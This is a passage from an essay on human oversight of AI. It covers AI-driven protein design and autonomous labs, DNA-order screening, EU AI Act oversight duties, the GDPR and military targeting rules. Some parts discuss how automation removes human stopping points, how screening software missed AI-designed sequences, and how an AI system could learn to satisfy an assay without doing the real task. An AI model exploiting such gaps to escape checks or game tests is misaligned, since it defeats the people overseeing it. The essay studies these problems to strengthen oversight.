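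Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) shows how much people can check with laboratory tests. Claude models designed minibinders, small proteins that bind to a target protein, as many medicines do. Claude ran publicly available specialist design models, improved the designs on the computer and picked those most likely to bind. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested 1,320 of the designs and found that 354 bound, covering 14 of the 15 targets. Success rates ranged from about 23% to 35% depending on the model and set-up, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic calls typical.

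Nearly three-quarters of the designs failed, even though Claude had selected them as good candidates. An alarm or a medicines list with that error rate would be useless, but here a failed design only costs some money and takes up a place on a test plate. Testing also showed differences between models that nobody could have found by studying the models themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 designed binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, while the generally more capable Mythos Preview failed. Anthropic doesn't know why, but it can still use the designs that worked.

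The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out that these are a company's claims about its own product. They are somewhat more credible because other companies took the measurements. Assays can also fail. Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because the protein clumped together and gave inconclusive data, and the company plans further tests to confirm the success rates.

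Anthropic's staff chose the targets and wrote a very long prompt. While Claude designed the proteins, they kept the computers running and approved requests to run code or use the network, but gave no scientific guidance. These approvals concerned computer access, so they were not a check on the proteins. Staff then ordered the designs from outside companies. This was a much better opportunity to stop, because the companies made nothing until they received the order.

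### A laboratory run by a language model

In an automated laboratory, designs can go straight to robots. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract from broken-up bacteria instead of in living cells. GPT-5 chose how much of each salt, sugar and other ingredient to add. Robots mixed the recipes in 384-well plates and measured how brightly a fluorescent test protein glowed. Software returned the results to GPT-5, which wrote notes on them and designed the next batch. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different recipes on 480 plates.

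A program checked every design before it could run. The program allowed only ingredients that were in stock, in permitted volumes, and required controls and four copies of each recipe. Some designs failed, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as were needed. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, so GPT-5 could not write its own. The staff were therefore mainly in the policy loop, setting rules for the machines to follow.

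Smith and colleagues say that people in the laboratory mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials, but their account includes human contributions that probably mattered more. Staff changed the stock solutions after GPT-5's notes flagged inconsistent results, and bought the ingredients it suggested when they were commercially available. Before the fourth round, they improved the bacterial extract and the DNA template, and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and another group's paper on the same problem. They also retested the best recipes by hand in small tubes. Yields jumped in the fourth round, but so many things had changed at once that nobody can tell how much of the jump came from GPT-5.

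The cheapest recipe made the test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that Olsen and colleagues reported in 2025. Smith and colleagues took the older figure from the published paper, so differences between the laboratories may explain part of the gap. A litre of the reaction cost $1,676 with the older recipe and about $1,280 with the new one. Most of that saving came from using less bacterial extract and less DNA template, the two most expensive ingredients. The standard protocol fixed both amounts. GPT-5's choices mattered more for the yield, which rose by 27%, though the better extract and template may have helped there too.

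The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* called the results measurable and the limitations significant, which seems fair. Ginkgo Bioworks was already selling the improved mixture when it announced the results, before the paper had been peer-reviewed. Little can go wrong with a mixture for making proteins in a test tube, but the sale shows how little time can pass between getting a result and selling a product based on it.

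### Reviewing thousands of reactions

The last three rounds covered about 15,000 recipes in two months. If a chemist had spent five minutes on each, the review would have taken roughly 1,270 hours, or nearly four people working full time for those two months.

Reading the recipes before running them might also have been of little use. In the first three rounds, a second language model, told to act as the lead scientist, criticised and scored each design, and the scores helped decide what to run. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in two later rounds that used no scoring. Smith and colleagues did not conclusively establish whether the scores helped, and an experienced chemist might have judged better than a language model. But when running a recipe costs so little, reading it first is worthwhile only if the reading is very informative.

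People can instead review the rules that every design must satisfy, and the control samples that show whether a plate ran properly. But someone has to think of each rule first. Smith and colleagues found basic design flaws in two plates only after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 reduced the required amount of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the total volume came out too high. The team then added a rule against this. In the other, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so the wells contained only two sugars and produced no protein.

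Smith and colleagues conclude that fewer than 1% of the designs were flawed, but this figure counts only the designs in which they found a flaw. A plate without any protein is easy to notice, while a recipe with half the intended amount of one salt might give ordinary-looking results. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the people who checked an agent's code also had trouble noticing defects that didn't make the program fail.

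A rule about volumes also doesn't check whether an experiment is dangerous. In *LabSafety Bench*, which includes hundreds of realistic laboratory situations, Yujun Zhou and colleagues tested 19 AI models on laboratory safety, and none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Newer models may do better, and the test did not involve staff or robots, so it can't show how often an automated laboratory would run an unsafe experiment. The results are still a reason not to leave hazard checks to the model that designs the experiments.

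In Boston, the main safeguard was physical. The robots could use only what people had put on the shelves, which held ingredients for a fairly harmless reaction. Whoever controls the stock can rule out whole classes of accident without reading the recipes. However, they have to reconsider the whole stock whenever they add something, because two ingredients may be safe separately and dangerous together. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 new ingredients during the project, and each purchase gave the staff a chance to review the stock this way.

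### What an assay misses

The detergent company's colour test can't show whether the enzyme will survive a year in a bottle, damage silk or harm the people who make it. In 1969 the British doctor M. L. H. Flindt reported lung disease in factory workers who had inhaled powdered detergent enzymes. The enzymes removed stains well, and no washing test would have revealed the problem. Manufacturers later put the enzymes in coated granules to keep the dust out of the air. Anthropic also says clearly that finding a protein that binds its target is only the beginning of developing a drug.

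Rare effects are difficult to find even when people look for them. If the enzyme gives one user in 10,000 a serious allergic reaction, a trial with 1,000 volunteers has about a 90% chance of finding no cases. Opacity contributes little to this problem, since natural enzymes can cause allergies too. But long experience with a natural enzyme gives people some idea of its effects, which they lack for a protein unlike anything in nature.

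Results may also depend on details of the test. Two of the recipes from the Boston laboratory made similar amounts of protein in small tubes, 3.04 and 2.75 grams per litre. In a 96-well plate, the first made 0.66 and the second 2.00. Smith and colleagues think the containers let in different amounts of oxygen. They also tried one of their best recipes on 12 other proteins. A standard laboratory method detected only six of them, and a more sensitive one detected nine. A company that scaled up production based on a single test could get much less protein than it expected.

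Testing many designs also produces many false passes. If only 10 of the company's 10,000 designs work and the assay wrongly passes 1% of the rest, about 100 useless enzymes will pass along with the 10 good ones. Repeating the test removes nearly all the accidental passes, but a protein that releases the dye without breaking down grease will pass every time. An AI system that learns from the results may propose more such proteins because they score well. A different kind of test would expose them, and the company could keep that test's results out of the AI system's data so that the system can't learn to satisfy it too.

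A successful assay can also make people too confident in the AI system's explanation of it. In the last round in Boston, recipes containing spermidine, a cheap ingredient, produced about twice as much protein at the median as those without it. GPT-5 attributed this to spermidine stabilising the molecules that make proteins. It may be right, but GPT-5 had also chosen which recipes contained spermidine, and those recipes may have been better in other ways. Smith and colleagues say its explanations need further experiments. Branda and Ciccozzi use the term "sovereignty trap" for the mistake of treating a tool that runs smoothly as proof that its user understands the subject. The company can safely sell an enzyme that works for unknown reasons, but it will have trouble predicting what happens when it changes the recipe.

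### An enzyme system nobody understands yet

People can't choose the right assay for a molecule if they don't know what it does. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had found a group of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Their genes sit next to a long row of repeated DNA, similar to the repeats in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic calls the new system ART, and its function is unknown.

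According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 Claude agents searched a huge database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, selected about 3,500 candidates and narrowed these to 20. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that they wanted agents because ordinary search programs sort sequences by predefined features and so miss unexpected ones. An expert may notice these, but she can't read billions of sequences.

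Experts can test 20 finalists, but this doesn't tell them whether the agents discarded a better candidate. The sepsis nurse has the same problem with patients who don't trigger an alarm. In basic research, a missed discovery does no immediate harm, and someone else may make it later. If the agents were searching for dangerous mutations, the discarded candidates would matter much more, and people would have to test a sample of them.

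People did more than the word "autonomous" suggests. They gave the agents instructions and, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), five examples of reverse transcriptases. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists carry out all the laboratory's experiments and that the laboratory doesn't handle microbes that can infect people. Early experiments indicate that the row of repeats produces a set of short RNA molecules, which makes a biological role more likely but doesn't show what that role is.

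The origin of the idea is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said in a New York Times article, reprinted by The Irish Times, that his group had studied the same enzymes for four years. His group hasn't published its findings, but he is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes the enzymes. He had used Claude for writing and other tasks, and had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes with it. His group had also told Claude about its analysis of data from a 2022 experiment, and Anthropic's agents later analysed the same data. He fears that Anthropic trained later models on what he shared, though he says he can't be sure and that coincidences happen.

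Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations, that its biologists can't see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. The journalists saw messages and other documents that seemed to confirm how much Mestre's group had used Claude. These records support his account of what he shared but not his suspicion about training.

No assay can settle this, because the enzymes will behave the same way whoever found them first. Yoon and colleagues say the agents' transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats while it examined the DNA. But the transcripts start after training, so they can't rule out that something in the training data made Claude more likely to notice. An independent check of that data could help, but the obstacle is concealment, in Burrell's sense, not the model's mathematics. So a laboratory test can replace an explanation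 when the question is whether a molecule works, but not when it is who deserves the credit or whether a company used someone's confidential work.

### The people who check DNA orders

Most laboratories buy long pieces of DNA from specialist suppliers, so someone outside the laboratory can refuse to build a dangerous design. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009, have agreed to check both the sequence and the customer before they deliver.

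Software first compares the order with sequences from dangerous microbes and toxins, and flags possible matches. A biologist examines each flag, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones and most matches don't indicate a threat. The supplier also checks whether the customer is who they claim to be and whether the order makes sense for their work. If doubts remain, it can ask questions, refuse the order or contact the authorities.

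The biologist does not need an explanation of the AI model that wrote the sequence, and she does not even need to know that an AI wrote it. Like the software maintainer, she can block a flagged order by not approving it.

Since a false alarm delays a legitimate customer by a few days and a miss could be disastrous, the supplier should set a low threshold for flags. But then nearly every flagged order the biologist sees will be harmless. If she goes years without seeing a dangerous one, she may stop expecting it. The supplier could keep her alert by sending realistic test orders from time to time.

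She can't catch the orders the software misses, because unflagged orders don't normally reach her. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening software had missed some AI-designed sequences, and developers updated the programs. The programs will need more updates as design models improve, so a supplier that screened well two years ago may not do so now.

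The rules behind these checks are uneven. In 2024 the US government published a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen. It did not bind other customers, and a presidential order in May 2025 called for it to be revised. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. Conscientious suppliers have to pay biologists and lose some impatient customers, while suppliers that skip the checks can deliver faster and more cheaply.

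AI companies can also restrict access before anyone has a sequence to order. In August 2026 Anthropic said it was keeping protein design out of the general release of Claude Fable 5 because people could misuse it, and that it planned to give trusted scientists access. The specialist design models in Anthropic's own campaign were publicly available, so the restriction mainly withholds Claude's skill at running them. This makes misuse harder for people without expertise, but it can't replace the supplier's check.

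### How automation removes stopping points

Claude designed its binders in sessions of one or two days, and the physical tests took weeks. That delay gives people time to look at a design, ask a colleague or change their minds. In *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI describes slow repetition of experiments as the bottleneck in much of life science and says autonomous laboratories are meant to remove it. OpenAI is probably right about the benefits, since patients also wait while scientists repeat experiments. But nobody designed the delay as a safety measure, so an organisation can easily remove it without considering its value for oversight.

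People could lose the step of placing the order in the same way. Anthropic's staff placed it this time, but Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that tested the binders, describes a next phase in which an AI system sends designs to an automated laboratory and learns from the data. If no person has to place the order, the project continues unless someone notices a problem and interrupts the machines.

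Outsourcing spreads the relevant knowledge among several organisations. The AI company may have a record of the customer explaining what the protein was for. The DNA supplier sees the sequence, and the testing laboratory sees how the protein behaves. Each could reasonably assume that another has checked for danger. In Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' terms, it becomes harder to trace the links between what the system does and the people who answer for it, even though each organisation keeps good records of its own part.

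The loss may not matter much to the detergent company, which could let an AI system order and test thousands of enzymes overnight and still rely on its own safety tests before selling one. A laboratory that works with living microbes has more reason to keep a person between design and construction, because a microbe could escape during testing, before any later review. Anthropic's biology laboratory currently has people in that role. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has not ruled out letting Claude operate the equipment in future, with what Hindustan Times describes as appropriate safeguards.

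## What the law requires and whether it secures control

Anthropic keeps people in its biology laboratory by choice, but the law requires human oversight for many other uses of AI. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in many medical devices. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes and systems built and used solely for scientific research, so parts of biotechnology fall outside it.

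### What the supplier must build

The Act calls the company that supplies a high-risk system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*. For the sepsis alarm, the provider would be the company that sold the network, and the deployer would be the hospital. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

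The system must also enable the nurse, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware that she may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of any available tools
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
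- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The nurse has to understand the network's capacities and limitations, which she could learn from good test results. Nothing on this list requires her to follow the network's calculations. Article 14 therefore fits the weaker version of the argument about opacity, in which people need evidence of when a system errs, and it does not rule out opaque systems in hospitals.

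The stop button suits machines that do harm by acting. If the sepsis alarm stays silent while a patient deteriorates, the nurse has nothing to stop. If an AI agent acts quickly, the person overseeing it may press the button after the damage has spread to other systems.

### What the hospital must do

Article 26 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act, sets out the deployer's duties. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. It must generally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which would help an inquiry find out what the nurse saw before a patient died.

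These duties are sensible but vague. "Support" could mean enough colleagues to examine every flagged patient, or only a phone number for technical problems. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law firm's commentary from In Principle, also finds the Act unclear about the specific duties of organisations that use AI systems.

### Two people for each match

Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

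Suppose a football stadium compares visitors' faces with photographs of banned fans. A second guard will catch some of the first guard's mistakes. But as with the two pharmacists, the second guard won't catch mistakes that both tend to make, such as confirming a match for a visitor who looks very much like a banned fan. Having two guards also makes it more likely that one of them rejects a correct match, but that is acceptable if the main danger is stopping the wrong person.

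The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. An innocent person has more to lose from a mistaken arrest than from missing a football match, so the exception can remove the second check where a mistake does the most harm. The police could reply that a dangerous suspect might escape while they wait for a second officer, but that would justify an exception for emergencies better than one for whole fields.

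### When the duties begin

Providers and deployers don't have to do any of this yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

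The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. In late October 2026 the Commission's website still showed the 27 July version. A breast-screening clinic has until August 2028 to prepare, and nobody can yet measure the effect of compliance.

### What the Act leaves open

The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer show where the Act is thorough and where it is thin.

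| Condition | What Articles 14 and 26 require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Means to override or stop the system; authority | Whether an override comes in time, and whether managers discourage it |
| Epistemic access | Understanding of the system's limits; help with interpreting its output; training | How many errors the person must be able to detect, and what evidence she has besides the output |
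| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias; necessary support | Caseload, time for each case, breaks and length of shifts |
| Fitting intentions | Nothing explicit | Quotas, bonuses and loyalty to an employer's guidelines |

The Act does more to give overseers power than to ensure they have the right intentions. Its most serious omission may be that it doesn't guarantee them enough time. An exhausted nurse with 40 alarms to answer can examine only a few patients, even with full authority and training. The duty to make people aware of automation bias is also a weak protection. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who had been warned about a discriminatory system rated it as fair as others rated the fair one.

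The Act requires "effective" oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch and no maximum share of correct outputs that she may wrongly change. The hypothetical pharmacist whose review raised the number of wrong medicine lists from 200 to 374 could have all the competence, training, authority and support that the Act requires, and an inspector who checked only those things would not find the problem.

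Technical standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have drafted a standard, EN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has cited a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. A draft doesn't have this effect, so for now providers have to work out for themselves how to show that their oversight is effective.

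If the final standard only requires providers to supply a stop button, a manual and a training course, they can comply without finding out whether anyone catches errors. It could instead require them to plant known errors and record how many the overseers correct, as in the test that Langer, Lazar and Baum describe. This would cost more, and the results might not apply to every hospital, but it would give inspectors evidence directly relevant to safety.

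### When a signature doesn't count

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European law, deals with decisions that people only appear to make. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Cornelia Kutterer of Université Grenoble Alpes suggests that organisations planning oversight take cues from it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

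A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign every refusal. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, the clerk must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and his involvement must be more than a token gesture. If he routinely applies whatever the computer produces, the decision still counts as automated.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 to the company that supplies a credit score. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information while the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether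 to lend. The court reasoned that otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its score and the bank wouldn't know enough to explain it.

This deals well with the problem of the clerk who signs everything, because it depends on what actually determined the refusal. Credit scores may still be legal under one of the exceptions. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit assessment, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

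Article 22 concerns who influences a decision, though, and human influence can make decisions worse. Suppose two banks buy the same accurate credit score. Clerks at the first nearly always follow it, while clerks at the second ignore it half the time and go by their impression of the applicant. The second bank can more plausibly say that people make its decisions, but it will probably refuse more applicants who would have repaid. The right to demand human intervention also helps only those who use it. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal one type of refusal.

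### Green's case against oversight rules

In a 2022 law journal article, Ben Green reviews 41 policies and divides them into three groups. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as the GDPR does. Others require that staff have discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice. The third group requires human oversight to be meaningful, for instance by requiring reviewers to understand the algorithm.

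Green finds problems with all three kinds of rule. An agency can get around the first with superficial human involvement. The second gives people discretion that research suggests they often use badly. The third relies on explanations and training, but Green finds little evidence that these make people good at spotting an algorithm's errors. The SCHUFA ruling came after his review and weakens his first objection, at least in Europe, but doesn't affect the other two.

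His more serious charge is that oversight rules make it easier to adopt algorithms that nobody should be using. A Wisconsin case shows how this can happen. In 2016 the state's supreme court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool with the secret formula, in sentencing, provided that they received written warnings about its limitations and the score was not the deciding factor. The court relied on judges to weigh a score properly even though neither they nor the defendant could see how the tool had calculated it. If judges can't do that, the safeguard that made the tool acceptable doesn't work.

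Green's alternative would require an agency to justify an algorithm, show that the proposed oversight works and win public approval before using the algorithm. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency. At present, the agency usually starts using the algorithm first, and critics then have to prove that oversight failed.

The Swedish mammography trial shows that organisations can produce this kind of evidence, and the radiologists' results would be a strong argument for permission. But the trial involved more than 100,000 women and took years. A town council that wants help sorting housing applications can't do anything similar, and Green's rule might stop it from using a simple tool that is better than its current method. A small trial with planted errors would be affordable, and for most public services it would be much better evidence than a policy document.

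The European Data Protection Supervisor, itself an EU institution, considers many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions too optimistic in its September 2025 paper. One is that an experienced professional will notice when the machine is wrong. But in the mammogram test that the paper cites, wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists.

### Why require oversight that catches few errors?

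Lawmakers may want a person involved for reasons other than catching errors. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, quotes a list of nine roles a person can play, including correcting errors, by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. A person can also shut the system down in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, take legal responsibility or slow the process down. Some roles are less admirable, such as keeping a "warm body" in a job or serving as proof that somebody has done something.

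On this view, a duty of oversight can be worthwhile even if the nurse misses most of the alarm's errors. It gives a patient's family someone to question and an inquiry records to read. It may also improve the design, because a provider that must build a system people can oversee has a reason to test it properly and describe its weaknesses. Under the AI Act, a provider that fails to do this risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Green's critics could add that hospitals and agencies will keep buying algorithms anyway, so a weak duty is better than none.

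The argument about design is plausible, but it depends on who gets the blame. DiNapoli describes what happened after the American destroyer *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. After investigating, the Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely. Steering control had passed from one station to another without the crew realising. Two years later, nobody responsible for developing or installing the system had faced any known consequences. If only the person nearest the controls is held responsible, her employer and the supplier have little reason to change anything.

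The AI Act is better than that, because Article 14 puts the first duty on the provider and Article 26 the next on the deployer. The nurse has no duties under either. Lawyers can establish this from the text, and can find gaps such as the missing limit on workload, but they can't tell whether a hospital that complies will harm fewer patients than one that doesn't. That would require comparing patients' outcomes before and after the rules apply, or between hospitals that interpret "support" generously and hospitals that don't.

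### American rules on health insurance and medical software

California has a narrower rule that addresses the kind of review Cigna's doctors carried out. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse, delay or change a patient's treatment on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor, as well as the patient's medical history and circumstances. The rule covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, so an insurer can't escape it by arguing that its program only matches codes.

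This is more demanding than a general duty of oversight, because it specifies what the reviewer must look at. An insurer would have trouble explaining how a doctor considered someone's medical history in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum time, so it would be harder to enforce against a doctor who spent 30 seconds on each file. It also doesn't address how often reviewers reach the right answer. Many large employers pay for their staff's care themselves, and state insurance laws generally don't apply to those employers' plans.

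Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a federal law of 2016, some software that advises doctors isn't regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so doesn't have to rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption, so the mammography network remains a medical device. For other tools, the law in effect lets a readable explanation replace a regulator's review. This calls for caution, because in the experiments on explanations doctors often accepted wrong advice even when they could see what it was based on.

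### Human judgment over the use of force

American policy allows an autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, to select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in January 2023, requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. It also requires rigorous testing.

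The directive applies only to weapons, so it doesn't cover software that recommends targets. DiNapoli considers this the main gap. He describes three technologies that the US Army tested in 2020. The first gathered information from many sources, the second recognised threats and produced coordinates, and the third matched targets with weapons. The directive covered none of them because none was a weapon, even though together they carried out much of the process of deciding what to attack. As a result, an analyst can approve a target chosen by software for which the policy has no public rule.

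DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for all AI used in targeting. He defines control as generally meaningful if a human can "understand and shape" the system's outcomes. People can meet this standard when they design and test the system, operate it, and supervise it, but less involvement at one stage requires more at another.

DiNapoli's standard is stricter than current policy in that it would cover target recommendations and require understanding, but it is looser than what many campaigners want. Three of the four earlier definitions he compares, including those of Article 36 and the Red Cross, also require a person to be able to intervene, and his does not. He thinks that requirement is unrealistic because many countries already use defensive weapons that shoot down rockets faster than an operator can react. He also believes that American practice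 already meets his standard, so adopting it would change written policy more than practice, except in target development.

How DiNapoli's standard applies to opaque systems depends on what he means by "understand". In one of his examples, an analyst asks an AI platform for ten priority targets and words the request carefully. DiNapoli says that nobody has meaningful control if the platform's developer doesn't understand how it produces its list, because of opaque design or inadequate testing. Read literally, this would rule out any large language model. Elsewhere he says that people can gain understanding from extensive testing, as Johannes Kepler understood how the planets move before Isaac Newton explained why. The second interpretation is more workable, but it makes the standard only as strict as the testing, and DiNapoli doesn't say how much testing is enough.

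DiNapoli regards this flexibility as a strength and compares it to the "reasonable person" in negligence law, whose meaning courts have worked out case by case. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because negligence cases are mostly public and the injured person can bring one, while targeting decisions are usually secret and the people they harm seldom get to court. DiNapoli himself cites Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for this combination of government secrecy and opaque AI.

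DiNapoli argues that war needs human judgment, using the example of an autonomous drone that follows a group of enemy fighters through a city, waits until fewer civilians are nearby, and fires. The strike is lawful, but one block later there would have been no civilians nearby at all. However, his standard wouldn't guarantee the human decision he wants, because under his definition nobody has to be watching the drone if its designers tested it thoroughly enough.

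### Rules that are changing quickly

American policy may already be moving away from direct human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting manual that the Pentagon revised without announcement in April 2026. The manual envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate them today. It also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so the reply does not contradict what the manual envisages for the future.

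In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the 2023 directive within 90 days, by early September. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried revision could weaken testing and lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He also warned that adversaries might trick hastily fielded weapons into such attacks so that allies would withdraw permission for American bases.

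Congress may write part of the policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment". A statute would be harder for a defence secretary to drop than a directive. But the phrase would remain vague, and the Pentagon would presumably still decide what counts as appropriate.

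### No treaty yet

Governments have not agreed on an international standard either. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the treaty's members, at a conference in November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group may recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, but it has no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

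According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross, which called the result a missed opportunity, wants a treaty banning weapons that target people directly and weapons whose behaviour is unpredictable. The ban on unpredictable weapons could cover an opaque system that nobody has tested well enough to know what it will attack.

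Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the existing laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. A commander can therefore break the law by launching an autonomous weapon, even without a treaty about such weapons. A treaty could add a duty that applies before the attack, such as a limit on where the weapon may operate or for how long. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block such a duty again in 2028.

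## Designs that aim for sufficient control

Since the AI Act sets no limit on errors, a hospital could set its own. It would decide how much harm it can tolerate, then let an AI system act alone only to the extent that harm stays within that limit. Some errors would still reach patients, so the hospital wouldn't have complete control, but it could test whether its control was sufficient.

### Good enough instead of best

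This way of choosing goes back to Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing. In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon imagined a simple animal that can see only a few steps ahead and must find food before it starves. If food is common enough, the animal can survive without planning or comparing every route to find the shortest. Simon thought people choose in a similar way, because finding the best option usually takes more knowledge and calculation than they can manage. They decide how good a result they can reasonably expect, which he called an aspiration level, and stop searching when an option reaches it.

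Goodrich, Stirling and Boer (1999), in *Satisficing Revisited*, turned this into a formal test that can guide the design of machines and describe how people behave. They score each option twice, once for its benefit and once for its cost. Option u is acceptable in situation θ if

μ_A(u, θ) ≥ b × μ_L(u, θ),

where μ_A is the benefit, μ_L is the cost and b sets how strict the test is. Suppose a hospital has an AI system that sorts referral letters from family doctors into urgent, soon and routine. On a scale from 0 to 1, letting the system sort every letter alone has a benefit of 0.9 and a cost of 0.6. Passing the doubtful letters to a hospital doctor has a benefit of 0.7 and a cost of 0.3. If b is 1, both options pass. If b is 2, sorting alone fails, because 0.9 is less than 1.2, and passing on the doubtful letters succeeds, because 0.7 is more than 0.6.

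The hospital can apply this test to an option without knowing what else is available, and it may find that every option fails. Goodrich and colleagues stress that even the best available option may be unacceptable, which is easy to overlook when a supplier shows that its product beats all the others.

The researchers tried the test on volunteers overseeing cruise control in a driving simulator. At random intervals another car cut in, and the driver had to decide whether the cruise control could cope or whether to brake. The researchers estimated the benefit of leaving it on from how fast the gap was closing, and the downside from how small the gap was. With b at 0.20, the test's predictions differed from the drivers' choices in 10% of samples, including 8.1% where it failed to predict braking. With b at 0.53, the total rose to 13%, but the share of missed braking fell to 4.9%. A designer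 who fears missed dangers more than needless braking would prefer the second value despite its higher total. The study compared the predictions with what drivers did, so it can't show that they braked when they should have.

### From a harm limit to an arrangement

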